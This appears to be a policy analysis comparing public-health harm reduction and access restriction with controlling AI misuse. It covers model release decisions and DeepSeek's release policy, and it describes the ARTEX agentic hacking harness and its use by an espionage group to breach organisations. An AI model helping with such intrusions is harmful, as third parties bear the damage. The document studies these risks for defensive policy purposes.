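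The unadjusted figures are less encouraging. Over the six years, quarterly deaths per 100,000 residents rose from 3.5 to 5.7 in municipalities that adopted the scheme and from 1.0 to 4.2 in the rest. The estimated benefit is a slower rise than the model predicts without naloxone, so it depends on how well the model accounts for the arrival of fentanyl and for differences between the towns. Xuan and colleagues also cite an Ontario study that found no link between pharmacy naloxone and lower death rates.

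Supervised injection sites let people inject drugs they bring with them while staff watch for overdoses. Marshall, Milloy and colleagues (2011), in *Reduction in overdose mortality after the opening of North America's first medically supervised safer injecting facility*, studied the site that opened in Vancouver in 2003. Within 500 metres of it, the rate of fatal overdoses fell by 35%, compared with 9% in the rest of the city. A city-wide trend would not easily explain this difference, but this was one site in an unusual neighbourhood, and something else could have changed there at the same time.

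### Whether safer drug use led to more of it

A drug user who expects a friend to have naloxone might take a larger dose. Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, looked for this kind of risk compensation by using differences in when American states passed laws to widen access to naloxone. They found that opioid-related emergency visits and theft rose after the laws passed, and that deaths did not fall on average.

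Critics replied that the date of a law is a poor guide to how much naloxone drug users carried, and that fentanyl was spreading in the same years. Xuan and colleagues avoided the first problem by using the quarter in which pharmacies in each town first dispensed naloxone, and they adjusted for fentanyl's share of local opioid deaths. They report that several other studies of state laws found lower mortality, though in one of these the result seems to come from states that adopted their laws before 2011.

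Extra emergency visits are also ambiguous evidence that naloxone increases drug use. A person who would have died without naloxone can survive and overdose again, which adds a visit. Trainers also tell bystanders to call an ambulance, which can add more. Extra thefts are harder to explain this way. Walley and colleagues found no significant change in hospital use. Their main results are death rates for whole communities, which already include deaths from any extra drug use that naloxone caused.

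*Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022) found that in American counties where syringe exchanges had recently opened, HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18%, but opioid deaths and hospital admissions rose. One objection is that exchanges tend to open where drug use is already getting worse, so deaths might have risen faster there anyway. The National Academies cite a 1995 expert panel that found no credible evidence that participants in needle programmes used more drugs. But the panel relied partly on users' own reports and predates fentanyl by two decades, so its finding doesn't rule out Packham's result.

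The National Academies found no evidence that the availability of methadone led more people to start using opioids, though they call the available test weak. They also found it hard to tell whether methadone prolongs dependence, because people who enter treatment had already failed to quit on their own.

School programmes that offer condoms or teach safer sex raise the same worry. The National Academies cite a review in which none of 11 studies of such teaching found a significant increase in how often teenagers had sex. But a measure can do no good even if it causes no risk compensation. In Seattle, students took large numbers of free condoms from baskets and vending machines at school, but neither sexual activity nor condom use increased, perhaps because the free condoms replaced ones they would have got elsewhere.

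Large increases in drug use therefore look unlikely, but smaller ones remain possible, especially since fentanyl arrived. The naloxone results also show that a researcher's choice of outcome matters, because emergency visits and deaths can move in opposite directions, and naloxone is meant to prevent deaths.

### Cars and cigarettes

Research on cars gives a clearer answer, because deaths on the road are easier to count than drug use. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers had responded to safety regulation by driving dangerously enough to cancel the benefit. Later research refuted this, according to the National Academies. Drivers did speed more, but fewer people died. A 1993 study estimated that air bags cut deaths by 14% to 26%.

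The same study found that deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car increased. This fits with drivers taking less care once they have an air bag. A device that protects the person taking a risk can shift some of the danger to people who never agreed to it, even when it lowers the total danger.

Drivers don't seem to respond to protection they don't notice. The National Academies quote the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, who found no measurable change in behaviour when safety measures were largely invisible to the user. He reported the same for measures that affect only the severity of a crash, not its likelihood. The air bag results seem to conflict with this second finding, since an air bag does nothing until the car has crashed. But drivers know the air bag is there, which may matter more.

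Some protections also depend on people using them. Wearing a seat belt roughly halves the risk of moderate to fatal injury in the front seats. Mandatory belt laws saved fewer lives than this would suggest, partly because many people ignored them, and unsafe drivers may have been the least likely to start wearing belts.

Low-tar and filter cigarettes are the main failure among attempts to make use less harmful. They looked safer, and tobacco companies made false claims about their benefits. According to the National Academies, they led more people to smoke and smokers to smoke more each day on average. Smokers also changed how they smoked. A testing machine takes puffs of a fixed size, but a smoker who gets too little nicotine can take deeper ones, so a cigarette could score well on the test without delivering much less tar to the lungs. There was therefore little or no fall in harm per use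 to offset the increase in smoking.

Air bags made crashes less deadly whatever drivers believed about them, whereas low-tar cigarettes could only help if smokers didn't change how they smoked. When users can undo a measure's benefit by changing their behavior, the measure needs to be tested with real users for long enough for them to adapt.

### Why attackers won't cooperate

People who inject heroin will walk across town for a clean needle because it lets them avoid hepatitis C without giving up the drug. Drug users cooperate like this throughout harm reduction. In Massachusetts, for example, they reported 87% of the naloxone rescues, usually of a friend.

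*Harm-reduction Approaches for Alcohol Use* (Collins and Clifasefi, 2026) traces harm reduction to grassroots groups led by users. In the treatments it describes, the clinician asks what the person wants to change and suggests safer ways to get there, without trying to control how much they drink. In a three-month randomised trial with homeless people who had severe alcohol problems, patients who received one such treatment, which didn't ask them to abstain, reduced their heaviest drinking and their alcohol-related harm more than those who got the usual services.

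By contrast, a less harmful version of a capability is less useful to an attacker. A terrorist's purpose is to cause harm. A ransomware gang wants money rather than suffering, but its victims pay only because the damage is serious. Both will refuse the safer version if they can find a substitute, and remove its safeguards if they can't.

Protecting the person who takes the risk can increase the danger to others. Advice on handling a pathogen safely saves lives in ordinary laboratories, but it also makes someone building a biological weapon less likely to fall ill before finishing it. Drug policy has no real equivalent, because a heroin user's hepatitis rarely benefits anyone else.

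The evidence is also limited because public health has mostly judged harm reduction by what happens to users. The National Academies considered judging tobacco products by their effect on people who breathe in other people's smoke, and found it difficult to name another field that had applied harm reduction in this way. In AI misuse, nearly all the harm that matters falls on third parties. Caulkins and Reuter describe a long dispute in drug policy over whether to count the harm that users do to themselves, and whether lawbreakers have any say in the policy. That dispute mostly disappears when the lawbreaker is planning an epidemic, but much of the evidence about protecting users also becomes irrelevant.

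The objection has limits, because most people who have a dangerous capability are not attackers. A student might let an AI agent probe servers without realising they belong to someone else, and a small company might publish a model without knowing it gives detailed help with toxins. Such people would probably accept safer default settings or free testing, much as drug users accept clean needles. These measures can prevent accidents and careless releases, but they do nothing about the few people who intend a catastrophe.

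Other people fall between these groups because they want money or a challenge and don't much care whether they get it legally. Software companies already pay outsiders to report security flaws instead of exploiting them. This is perhaps the closest equivalent to methadone for hackers, since it gives them part of what they want in a less harmful way. How many attackers would accept depends on how the payment compares with what they could earn from crime, and payment is no substitute for someone who wants to kill.

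### Measures that need no consent from the attacker

The best parallel to AI misuse in the public health literature comes from Scottish pubs, where people in drunken fights caused serious injuries by using broken glasses as weapons. One programme served drinks in glasses that crumbled instead of breaking into sharp pieces. This didn't require the fighters' cooperation, and some of them presumably wanted to do as much damage as they could. The National Academies thought the new glass was highly unlikely to increase fighting, and suggested it might even reduce it if the purpose of a fight was to injure the other person as badly as possible. They based this on reasoning rather than measurement, but the example is relevant to AI misuse because the glass protects victims from people who mean harm.

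Sorting measures by whose cooperation they need gives a rough guide to which ones carry over.

| Public health measure | Who has to cooperate | Nearest counterpart for AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Clean needles | The person injecting | Safer default settings, for careless users only |
| Opioid agonist treatment | The patient, often for years | Payment for reporting software flaws, for some hackers |
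| Supervised injection | The person injecting, who has to come to the site | Monitored access to a hosted model, if the attacker has no substitute |
| Low-tar cigarettes | The smoker, who has to smoke as before | A weakened model, if users can't restore what the developer removed |
| Naloxone | A bystander | Backups, emergency response and medical treatment for victims |
| Safer bar glasses, guard rails, street lighting | The pub or the road authority | Automatic software updates, cleaner indoor air, screening of DNA orders |

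The measures in the last two rows have true counterparts because they protect people whether or not the attacker agrees. Naloxone's counterpart is only partial. A friend who carries naloxone is often present when the overdose happens, but an attacker's friends are unlikely to rescue the victims. The rescuers have to come from the victims' side, as when a hospital restores its own files after an attack.

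Supervised injection sites resemble hosted AI models in that staff can see what is happening and step in, but only for people who choose to use the service. Most drug users who visit a site have reason to prefer it to an alley, but attackers have good reason to run a private copy of an open-weight model instead of using a hosted one. Monitoring hosted models therefore mainly catches opportunistic actors.

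Even for the true counterparts, the numbers from public health don't apply to AI. Attackers test defences and move to weaker targets, whereas drivers don't look for a way round a guard rail. Evans's finding about invisible measures is also a weaker guide here, because a failed attack reveals that the defence exists. The experience with fentanyl suggests that protection built against one hazard may work less well once a stronger hazard replaces it, and AI capabilities change faster than the drug supply.

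The viruses in Hai Phong also suggest that partial coverage can be enough against a hazard that spreads poorly but too little against one that spreads easily. Good backups in a third of hospitals would protect those hospitals even if the rest did nothing. If a third of buildings had clean air, fewer people in those buildings would catch a pathogen that spreads easily, but it could still cause a global epidemic.

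These measures do need cooperation from somebody, such as a software company, a hospital or a building owner. Such organisations are easier to deal with than attackers because governments can find and regulate them. American law requires car makers to install seat belts, whether or not the buyer wants them. Cost is more often the obstacle. The National Academies quote an estimate that requiring air bags for drivers costs $6,700 per year of life saved, while requiring them for both drivers and passengers costs $62,000.

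Compliance would matter even more than it does in road safety, because attackers look for targets with weak defences, such as a hospital that hasn't updated its software. A driver who won't wear a seat belt mostly endangers himself, and other drivers don't target him for it, but the organisations that are slowest to adopt a defence may end up taking a growing share of the attacks.

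## What public health shows about restricting access when a ban leaks

Restricting access to something dangerous doesn't require people's cooperation, but determined people can often get round the restriction by finding another supplier or switching to a substitute. Governments have restricted poisons, painkillers, alcohol and opioids, and death records show that some of these restrictions saved many lives even though they leaked. At least one probably did more harm than good.

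### Toxic gas in British homes

In the 1950s, British homes used coal gas, which contained enough carbon monoxide to kill. Suppliers gradually switched to gas without carbon monoxide, for reasons unrelated to suicide. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they rose in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of the deaths in 1963, or about 2,300, and almost none in 1975. Total suicides therefore fell by nearly as much as gas suicides did.

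In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) found that gas suicides declined in both sexes and all age groups as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. He thought that neither better psychiatric care nor the work of charities could explain the decline.

It is less clear how many people switched to another method. *An Urgent Need to Restrict Access to Pesticides Based on Human Lethality* reports no compensating rise in other methods during the British decline, but Kreitman reported that other methods had generally become more common, markedly so in some groups. In a 2021 review, *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, Lim, Buckley and colleagues estimated that suicides by other methods in England and Wales were 28% more frequent after the gas began to change. The result was much worse in Scotland, where gas suicides fell by 95% between 1962 and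 1975 but total suicides fell by only 10%, which implies that other methods offset about three-quarters of the gain.

The response also differed by age and sex. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) found that in England and Wales, drug overdoses partly replaced gas among women and younger men. Older men hardly switched, even though doctors prescribed them the relevant drugs more often. A substitute apparently has to be acceptable to the person as well as available.

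Suicide rates have also risen while a new method was spreading. *Suicide epidemics* reports that among men in England and Wales between 1919 and 1935, suicides by gas rose by 7.4 per 100,000, while suicides by all other methods fell by only 0.9. If easy access had affected only the choice of method, the fall would have matched the rise. After 1975 another form of gas poisoning became common, and by 1992 the total male rate had risen from 12.4 to 15.2 per 100,000. The benefit of removing one method can therefore shrink when a new one appears.

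*Controlling Access to Suicide Means* explains why restricting access to a method can prevent a death and not just postpone it. Suicidal crises are usually short, and many people seem to prefer one method. If that method is out of reach, the crisis may pass before they find another. Those who switch are more likely to survive if the substitute is less lethal.

Clarke and Mayhew thought the gas story greatly strengthened the case for preventing crime by removing opportunities, since it showed that this could work even for deeply motivated acts. That seems right for impulsive crimes, but the gas story is weaker evidence that removing opportunities would stop planned ones, because a gang's wish for money doesn't pass in a few hours.

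### Pesticides in Sri Lanka

In the mid-1990s, Sri Lanka had one of the world's highest suicide rates, at 47 per 100,000 people a year, and pesticides caused about 80% of the deaths. Many small farmers kept these chemicals at home. Between 1984 and 1997, the government banned the most toxic products. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) reports that the country had 3,772 fewer suicides in 2005 than in 1995, a fall of 44%.

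The government phased out three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011. Knipe and colleagues compared later suicides with the number expected from the 2001 to 2010 trend. In 2015 there were 937 fewer pesticide suicides than expected, and 394 more by other methods. Total suicides were 495 below the expected number, so roughly half the benefit remained after substitution. The three numbers don't add up because each comes from a separate model. Unemployment was falling and health care was improving in the same years, but Knipe and colleagues argue that neither could explain such an abrupt drop.

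The bans seem to have worked largely by making attempts less deadly. Noghrehchi, Dawson and colleagues (2024), in *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka*, followed 79,780 self-poisoning patients at ten hospitals. After the bans, the proportion who had taken pesticides fell from 45.5% to 27.5%, while the proportion who had taken medicines doubled. Many people still harmed themselves, but the share of all patients who died fell from 6.5% to 1.7%. Similarly, suicides in Samoa rose after a weedkiller arrived and fell after the government banned it, but suicide attempts did not follow that pattern.

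A later set of bans went less well. By 2015 Sri Lanka had restricted four much less toxic pesticides, for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Pesticides' share of poisonings didn't change, but in Noghrehchi and colleagues' model the death rate among people who took pesticides roughly doubled. The researchers suspect that people switched to more toxic products still on sale. The evidence for this is weaker, since fewer hospitals took part after 2016 and a national ban leaves no comparison group. Still, it suggests that restricting the less toxic of two products can backfire.

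### Paracetamol packs, bridges and guns

Britain's limit on pack sizes for paracetamol, a common painkiller that damages the liver in overdose, was much easier to get round. From September 1998, pharmacies could sell at most 32 tablets in a pack and other shops 16, but anyone could buy more at a second shop. The government put similar limits on aspirin so that people would not switch to it.

*Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013) estimated that England and Wales had 765 fewer deaths in the eleven years after pack sizes were reduced than earlier trends predicted, a fall of 43%. The estimate covers suicides and deaths of undetermined intent that involved paracetamol alone, with or without alcohol.

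Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, had already questioned whether the pack-size limits caused the fall in paracetamol deaths. They found that these deaths dropped suddenly when the limits began, but that deaths from aspirin and antidepressants fell in a similar way. Buckley and Gunnell (2007) replied in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* that paracetamol deaths had averaged 212 a year before the limits and 154 afterwards, and said readers might find Morgan and colleagues' conclusion puzzling.

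The aspirin comparison is weak evidence because aspirin packs had shrunk too. The fall in antidepressant deaths is harder to explain, since those drugs need a prescription and the new limits did not apply to them. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* also reports that Scotland did not see the same benefits as England and Wales. The limits probably helped, but by less than 43%. They are also aimed at impulsive overdoses. A study of patients in New South Wales, *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, supports smaller packs for that reason but describes them as unlikely to prevent repeated poisonings.

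*Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reviews of restrictions on access to means of suicide, covering 179 studies. Bans on very toxic pesticides reduced total suicides and worked better than licensing. Barriers on bridges and cliffs had large effects at the protected sites. In one review, deaths at those sites fell by 86% and deaths by jumping at nearby sites rose by 44%, but the fall outweighed the rise. Studies of gun restrictions were weak and showed small effects, perhaps partly because some households own several guns. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews critically low in quality, and most of the underlying studies were observational.

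### Heroin and OxyContin

Restricting access can also reduce deaths among people dependent on opioids, whose motive lasts longer than that of someone in a short crisis. When heroin suddenly became scarce in Australia at the start of 2001, prices rose and purity fell. Opioid overdose deaths among people aged 15 to 54 dropped from more than 900 in 2000 to fewer than 400 in 2001, and stayed low for several years. Some users injected cocaine or methamphetamine instead, which caused other problems, but these drugs rarely stop a person's breathing as heroin does.

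Nobody has firmly established the cause of the shortage. Police had seized several large shipments and arrested major traffickers, but traffickers may also have chosen to move into methamphetamine. The episode is therefore better evidence that scarcity can reduce harm than that police can create scarcity at will.

OxyContin, a prescription opioid, is the clearest case of a restriction that moved people to something worse. Users crushed the slow-release pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer replaced them with pills that were hard to crush. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared American states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. Misuse fell most in the states where it had been most common, but heroin deaths also rose most there. The paper attributes a substantial share of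 the later national rise in heroin deaths to the new pill.

The new pill deterred people from crushing it, as intended. But users could switch to heroin, which was cheap, widely available and similar in effect. The switch was dangerous because they couldn't tell how strong a dose was, and it became more dangerous when fentanyl later entered the heroin supply. The comparison between states doesn't prove that every extra heroin death came from the reformulation, because heroin markets were expanding anyway. But it is hard to see why they would have expanded fastest in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest if the reformulation had played no part.

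### The fall in American overdose deaths

American overdose deaths fell from about 110,000 in 2023 to about 80,000 in 2024, and researchers disagree about how much a fentanyl shortage contributed. Vangelov and colleagues argue that it was an important cause in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026). Fentanyl became less pure, seizures fell, and users of online drug forums discussed shortages more often. Deaths also fell in Canada at about the same time, which American treatment programmes and naloxone can't easily explain. Vangelov and colleagues suggest that Chinese action against suppliers of the raw chemicals may have contributed to the shortage.

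The Drug Enforcement Administration's 2025 threat assessment is consistent with the purity claim. It put the average purity of fentanyl powder at about 11% in 2024, down from almost 20% the year before. Weaker powder could reduce deaths even if just as many people used it just as often.

The decline has other possible explanations. Naloxone and treatment had become easier to get, many users had switched from injecting to smoking, and many of the people at highest risk had already died. Deaths also began to fall in some eastern states well before they fell in the west, which doesn't fit a single national shock very well, although dealers in different regions may have different suppliers. Several of these causes could have worked together. A shortage explains the parallel with Canada better than the other causes do, but nobody has convincingly measured how much of the decline it caused.

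It is also too early to know whether a shortage would last. After China controlled all fentanyl-type drugs in 2019, direct shipments to the United States dropped, but Mexican groups took over production using Chinese chemicals. Traffickers could adapt again, possibly by switching to even stronger synthetic opioids.

### Alcohol Prohibition and the potency argument

The United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991) estimates drinking from indirect signs, such as deaths from liver cirrhosis and arrests for drunkenness, because there were no legal sales to count. By these estimates, drinking first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to about 60% or 70% within several years as illegal supply grew.

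Even this leaky ban therefore came with a large fall in drinking. But consumption hardly changed right after the ban ended, which suggests that by then the law itself was preventing little drinking. Any health gains must also be weighed against the violence of illegal markets, the cost of enforcement and the people poisoned by badly made spirits.

Critics of prohibition often argue that bans favour stronger products, a claim known as the iron law of prohibition. A smuggler can hide a case of whisky more easily than beer containing the same amount of alcohol, and drinkers shifted towards spirits during Prohibition. The replacement of heroin by fentanyl, which is stronger, fits the same pattern.

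The argument that bans push people towards stronger products does not always hold. Heroin was illegal for decades before fentanyl replaced it in North America, and many countries with similar bans have seen no such replacement. In Sri Lanka, the first bans moved people towards less deadly poisons because the government banned the most toxic products and left milder ones on sale. The argument applies best when a ban covers both strong and weak products and sellers have to hide what they carry.

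### When friction lowers harm

A small model helps to explain why some leaky restrictions succeed and others fail. Suppose a fraction $\ell$ of users still get the restricted thing as before. Of the others, a fraction $q$ turn to a substitute, which does $h$ times as much harm per use as the original. If total harm was 1 before the restriction, it is now

$$\ell + (1-\ell)\,q\,h$$

so harm has fallen by $(1-\ell)(1-qh)$.

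Leakage of the original product shrinks a restriction's benefit but can't turn it into a loss. If 30% of users evade the restriction, half of the rest switch to a substitute, and the substitute is 40% as harmful, total harm falls by 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. The restriction backfires only if $qh$ is greater than 1, where $q$ is the share of non-evaders who switch and $h$ is the substitute's harm relative to the original. With the same leakage and switching, a substitute 2.5 times as harmful as the original would raise total harm by about 18%. Bootleg spirits count as a substitute here, since they can be more dangerous than the legal kind.

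If the restrictions caused all the changes in the suicide figures, $qh$ was about 0.1 for British gas on Clarke and Mayhew's counts, about 0.5 for the later Sri Lankan bans and almost 0.8 for gas in Scotland. For OxyContin, it was probably close to 1 or higher.

The model leaves out the costs of enforcement and the effects of delay. Delay prevents harm permanently if the motive fades before the person finds a way around the ban. Otherwise, it only postpones the harm, unless someone uses the time to prepare.

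| Restriction | How committed the users were | Nearest substitute | How long it held | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British coal gas | Often in a short crisis | Other methods, less acceptable to many | Permanently, though a new method spread later | Large fall in England and Wales, small in Scotland |
| Sri Lanka's most toxic pesticides | Often impulsive | Medicines and milder pesticides, mostly less deadly | Permanently | Large fall |
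| Paracetamol packs | Mixed, with most effect on impulsive overdoses | More packs from another shop | At least eleven years | Probable fall, size disputed |
| Australian heroin shortage | Many dependent | Stimulants, a poor replacement | Several years | Large fall in overdose deaths |
| Alcohol Prohibition | Mostly casual, some dependent | Illegal alcohol, sometimes more dangerous | Drinking partly recovered within several years | Less drinking, more crime |
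| OxyContin reformulation | Many dependent | Heroin, a close and more dangerous replacement | The pill stayed hard to crush, but users switched quickly | Little or no benefit, probably a loss |
| Possible fentanyl shortage | Mostly dependent | Other synthetic opioids | Unknown | Large fall in deaths, cause disputed |

Users' commitment alone doesn't predict whether a restriction works. Australia's heroin users were at least as dependent as many OxyContin users, but they had no equally good opioid to switch to. Restrictions do worst when users have a lasting motive and a close substitute that is at least as harmful. They are most likely to succeed when many users act on impulse, or when the substitutes are clearly less dangerous.

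How a restriction discourages use also matters. Caulkins and Reuter note that if users cut back only a little when a drug's price rises, they spend more in total and sellers earn more. Making a drug harder to find reduces use without that side effect.

### What this suggests for AI attackers

None of these cases involved AI, and nobody has measured how would-be attackers respond when a model refuses to help them, so applying the cases to AI is inference.

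Opportunistic actors probably resemble people who act on impulse. A student who wants to take down a school's network before an exam might give up if a hosted model refuses, and after the exam the motive is gone. A modest obstacle could therefore prevent some attacks altogether. This is worthwhile even if each such person poses little risk, because there are many of them. Similarly, the National Academies cite an estimate that light drinkers account for almost half of all alcohol-related damage because they are so numerous.

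But if an open-weight model gives equally good help, the student only needs to download it. That takes less effort than walking to a second shop for more paracetamol, and the student can keep the file for next time. The obstacle would then deter only people who don't know about the open-weight model or can't run it.

Sophisticated actors are more like dependent drug users because their motive lasts. They can usually find or steal a substitute, so restricting access mostly delays them. Restriction could still reduce harm if the substitute is less capable, as in Australia, where heroin users did not find an equally dangerous replacement.

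How much a restriction helps depends on the substitutes available. In the earlier example, opportunistic actors account for 1.0 expected attacks a year and sophisticated actors for 0.5. Suppose that the restriction has no leaks, and let $h$ be an attack's chance of success with the substitute relative to the original. If 20% of opportunistic actors switch to a substitute with $h = 0.5$, their expected attacks fall to 0.1. If 95% of sophisticated actors switch to one with $h = 0.9$, theirs fall only to about 0.43. The total falls by 65%, from 1.5 to about 0.53. But if a good open-weight model is easy to find, and 80% of opportunistic actors switch to it with $h = 0.9$, the total is about 1.15, a fall of only 23%. These numbers are all invented, but in this example the better substitute for opportunistic actors removes almost two-thirds of the restriction's benefit.

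The restriction could also backfire. If a hosted model refuses too many ordinary questions about security, curious users may move to open-weight models with no working safeguards or company monitoring. Some of them might later do things that the hosted service would have blocked or noticed. This would resemble the switch from OxyContin to heroin, although most of these users mean no harm, and their move matters much less than a committed attacker's.

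The pesticide bans suggest restricting the most dangerous capabilities first. The limits on aspirin suggest restricting close substitutes at the same time. A developer that withholds a model while competitors publish equivalents is like a city that puts a barrier on one of several neighbouring bridges, except that attackers can switch to another model without travelling.

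## What changes when copies of a model cost nothing

Pesticides and heroin are physical goods. Somebody has to make every bottle and dose, and whatever one person uses is gone. An AI model is a file, so nothing comparable keeps it scarce once somebody has published it.

### Seizing a shipment and deleting a file

When police seize a kilo of heroin, nobody can use that kilo and the traffickers have to pay for another. If they lose a fraction $s$ of what they send, they have to send $1/(1-s)$ kilos for each kilo that arrives, which is 1.25 kilos if they lose a fifth and 2 if they lose half. They pass on some of this cost, along with a premium for the risk of prison, and some buyers use less at the higher price. The effect can be small, since a shipment lost near the poppy farms is cheap to replace.

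Deleting copies of a model does not deplete the supply or raise the price, because replacing them requires no manufacturing and so adds no cost for a seller to pass on. If 1,000 people each have a copy and the police delete 999 of those copies, the last holder can put the file back online, and anyone with a gigabit connection can download a terabyte in a little over two hours.

Running a model doesn't use it up, so someone who has downloaded one never needs to contact the source again. A dependent heroin user keeps going back to a dealer, and each visit gives the police a chance to catch one of them.

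If police intercept 70% of a drug, users have to share the remaining 30% until traffickers can send more. But if a government blocks 70% of attempts to download a model, each of the other attempts still yields a complete copy, which can be passed on to everyone else. The model therefore tends to spread until it reaches everyone who wants it enough to look for it.

Removing a file from the main download sites still makes it harder to find, which may stop a casual user but rarely does more. After its release, it emerged that the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that it still circulates widely.

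### The withdrawal of ARTEX

The same thing happened to a hacking tool called ARTEX in October 2026. ARTEX is a harness, or software wrapped around a language model. According to the technology news site iTnews, it gives the model a command shell, a shared record of what it has discovered, and a planner that divides a break-in into tasks for several AI agents. The user chooses the model, which can come from Anthropic, OpenAI or any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface.

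On 17 October a Chinese-linked espionage group, which the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, started using ARTEX. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries, telecom providers and American defence companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had breached nine of them. The group ran ARTEX mostly on a DeepSeek model, and a human operator stepped in at decision points.

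The developer, known only as Autumn-27, withdrew the code in October because of the misuse. Several groups, including extortion gangs, had been using it since late August. Anyone who already had the code could keep using it after the withdrawal, and copies still circulate, including localised versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO.

Attackers also had substitutes. The security company Kaspersky found that another group had used CyberStrikeAI, a free security-testing framework, against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. A third framework, HexStrike AI, connects models to more than 150 security tools.

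Rohit Nambiar, a threat researcher at Google, described the ARTEX activity his team had seen as a warning shot from low-skilled attackers, and found no evidence of hacking without a human in charge. The attackers relied on stolen credentials and unpatched systems, as they did before AI. ARTEX even writes its own name into file and account names. It mostly adds speed and breadth. Microsoft found that another group using ARTEX sometimes went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to the target's cloud systems in under three hours. In the formula for expected harm, ARTEX probably raises the number of attempts per attacker more than the chance that each attempt succeeds.

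### Counting releasers

Since one published copy can supply everyone, control depends less on how many people want a capability than on how many organisations could publish it. Suppose that $m$ releasers each have a model with the capability, and that each independently publishes or leaks it within a year with probability $r$. The chance that no open copy exists at the end of the year is

$$(1-r)^m$$

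This has the same form as the chance of a year without a successful attack, with releasers in place of holders.

| Releasers | $r$ = 1% | $r$ = 5% | $r$ = 10% | $r$ = 20% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 12% | 1% |

At $r$ = 10%, the capability has a 73% chance of staying closed for the year if there are three releasers, but only a 35% chance if there are ten. Extra years have the same effect as extra releasers, so the chance that three releasers go three years without a release is 39%.

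Restraint by a few developers achieves little when there are many others. If one of ten developers keeps a promise never to publish, the chance that no open copy appears rises from 35% to 39%. If one of three does, it rises from 73% to 81%. If any developer is certain to publish, the others' restraint can delay the release but can't prevent it. An agreement among most developers is therefore much less effective than you would expect from the number of signatures, unless it includes those most likely to publish.

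Measures that lower $r$ for everyone do better. Cutting $r$ from 10% to 5% for all ten developers raises the chance of no open copy from 35% to 60%. Better protection against theft could help lower $r$, since a stolen model can also end up online.

The assumption of independence is questionable here too, because one law can restrain every developer in a country and one popular release can push all competing developers to publish. As with attacks, these common causes make it more likely that no one releases the capability than the formula implies. The number of developers who could release it also grows as training gets cheaper, so the chance of keeping a particular capability closed falls every year.

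### The unilateralist's curse

Ten careful and well-meaning developers can still produce a bad release, a problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each developer publishes only if it believes the benefits outweigh the harm. One release is enough, so the most optimistic developer in effect decides for everyone. If publication would do more harm than good, and each developer has an independent 10% chance of misjudging this, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten will publish.

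Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to what the others think, even when they disagree. If the ten developers published only when at least six of them judged it beneficial, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 65% to about one in 7,000. That figure assumes that their errors are independent, which is unrealistic for companies that read the same research and face the same commercial pressures. Majority rule could also block a beneficial release, but unlike a mistaken release, that error can be corrected by publishing later.

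In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely*. OpenAI published the model the following month.

The curse explains only releases caused by errors of judgment. A company that lags behind its competitors may publish because free models attract customers, whatever it thinks about the risks. Deferring to other people's estimates wouldn't change that incentive.

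### Signs that releasers are holding back

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and in late 2026 several of these companies became more cautious.

DeepSeek made the most explicit commitment. In December it published a policy, described in TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), that sorts each new model into one of three levels. The company assesses four areas separately: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It can publish a model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. A model that equals or beats that one needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek can publish its weights only with documented evidence that the model stays far enough below the company's red lines.

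DeepSeek also says it will test models it is considering publishing without the safeguards of its hosted service, because people who download a model won't have to use those safeguards. Inc. Russia reports that if DeepSeek can't show a large enough safety margin, it can postpone the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's capabilities. DeepSeek hasn't announced that any particular model will stay closed.

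This is a large change for the company. A year earlier, it released its v3.2 model without mentioning any safety tests in the documentation, as Transformer noted at the time. The omission was not unusual. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report.

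The policy has two weaknesses. DeepSeek judges its own models, against red lines that it says rest mainly on expert judgment. The levels also depend on what other companies have done. If an American company launches a much better hosted model, a DeepSeek model that was at the frontier in January may no longer be there in June, and the condition for publishing it becomes easier to meet. But attackers may be no better off than before, because the new American model has safeguards. The policy is therefore better suited to delaying the release of a capability than to preventing it. Red-line analysis at the second level could still block some releases if the company applies it strictly.

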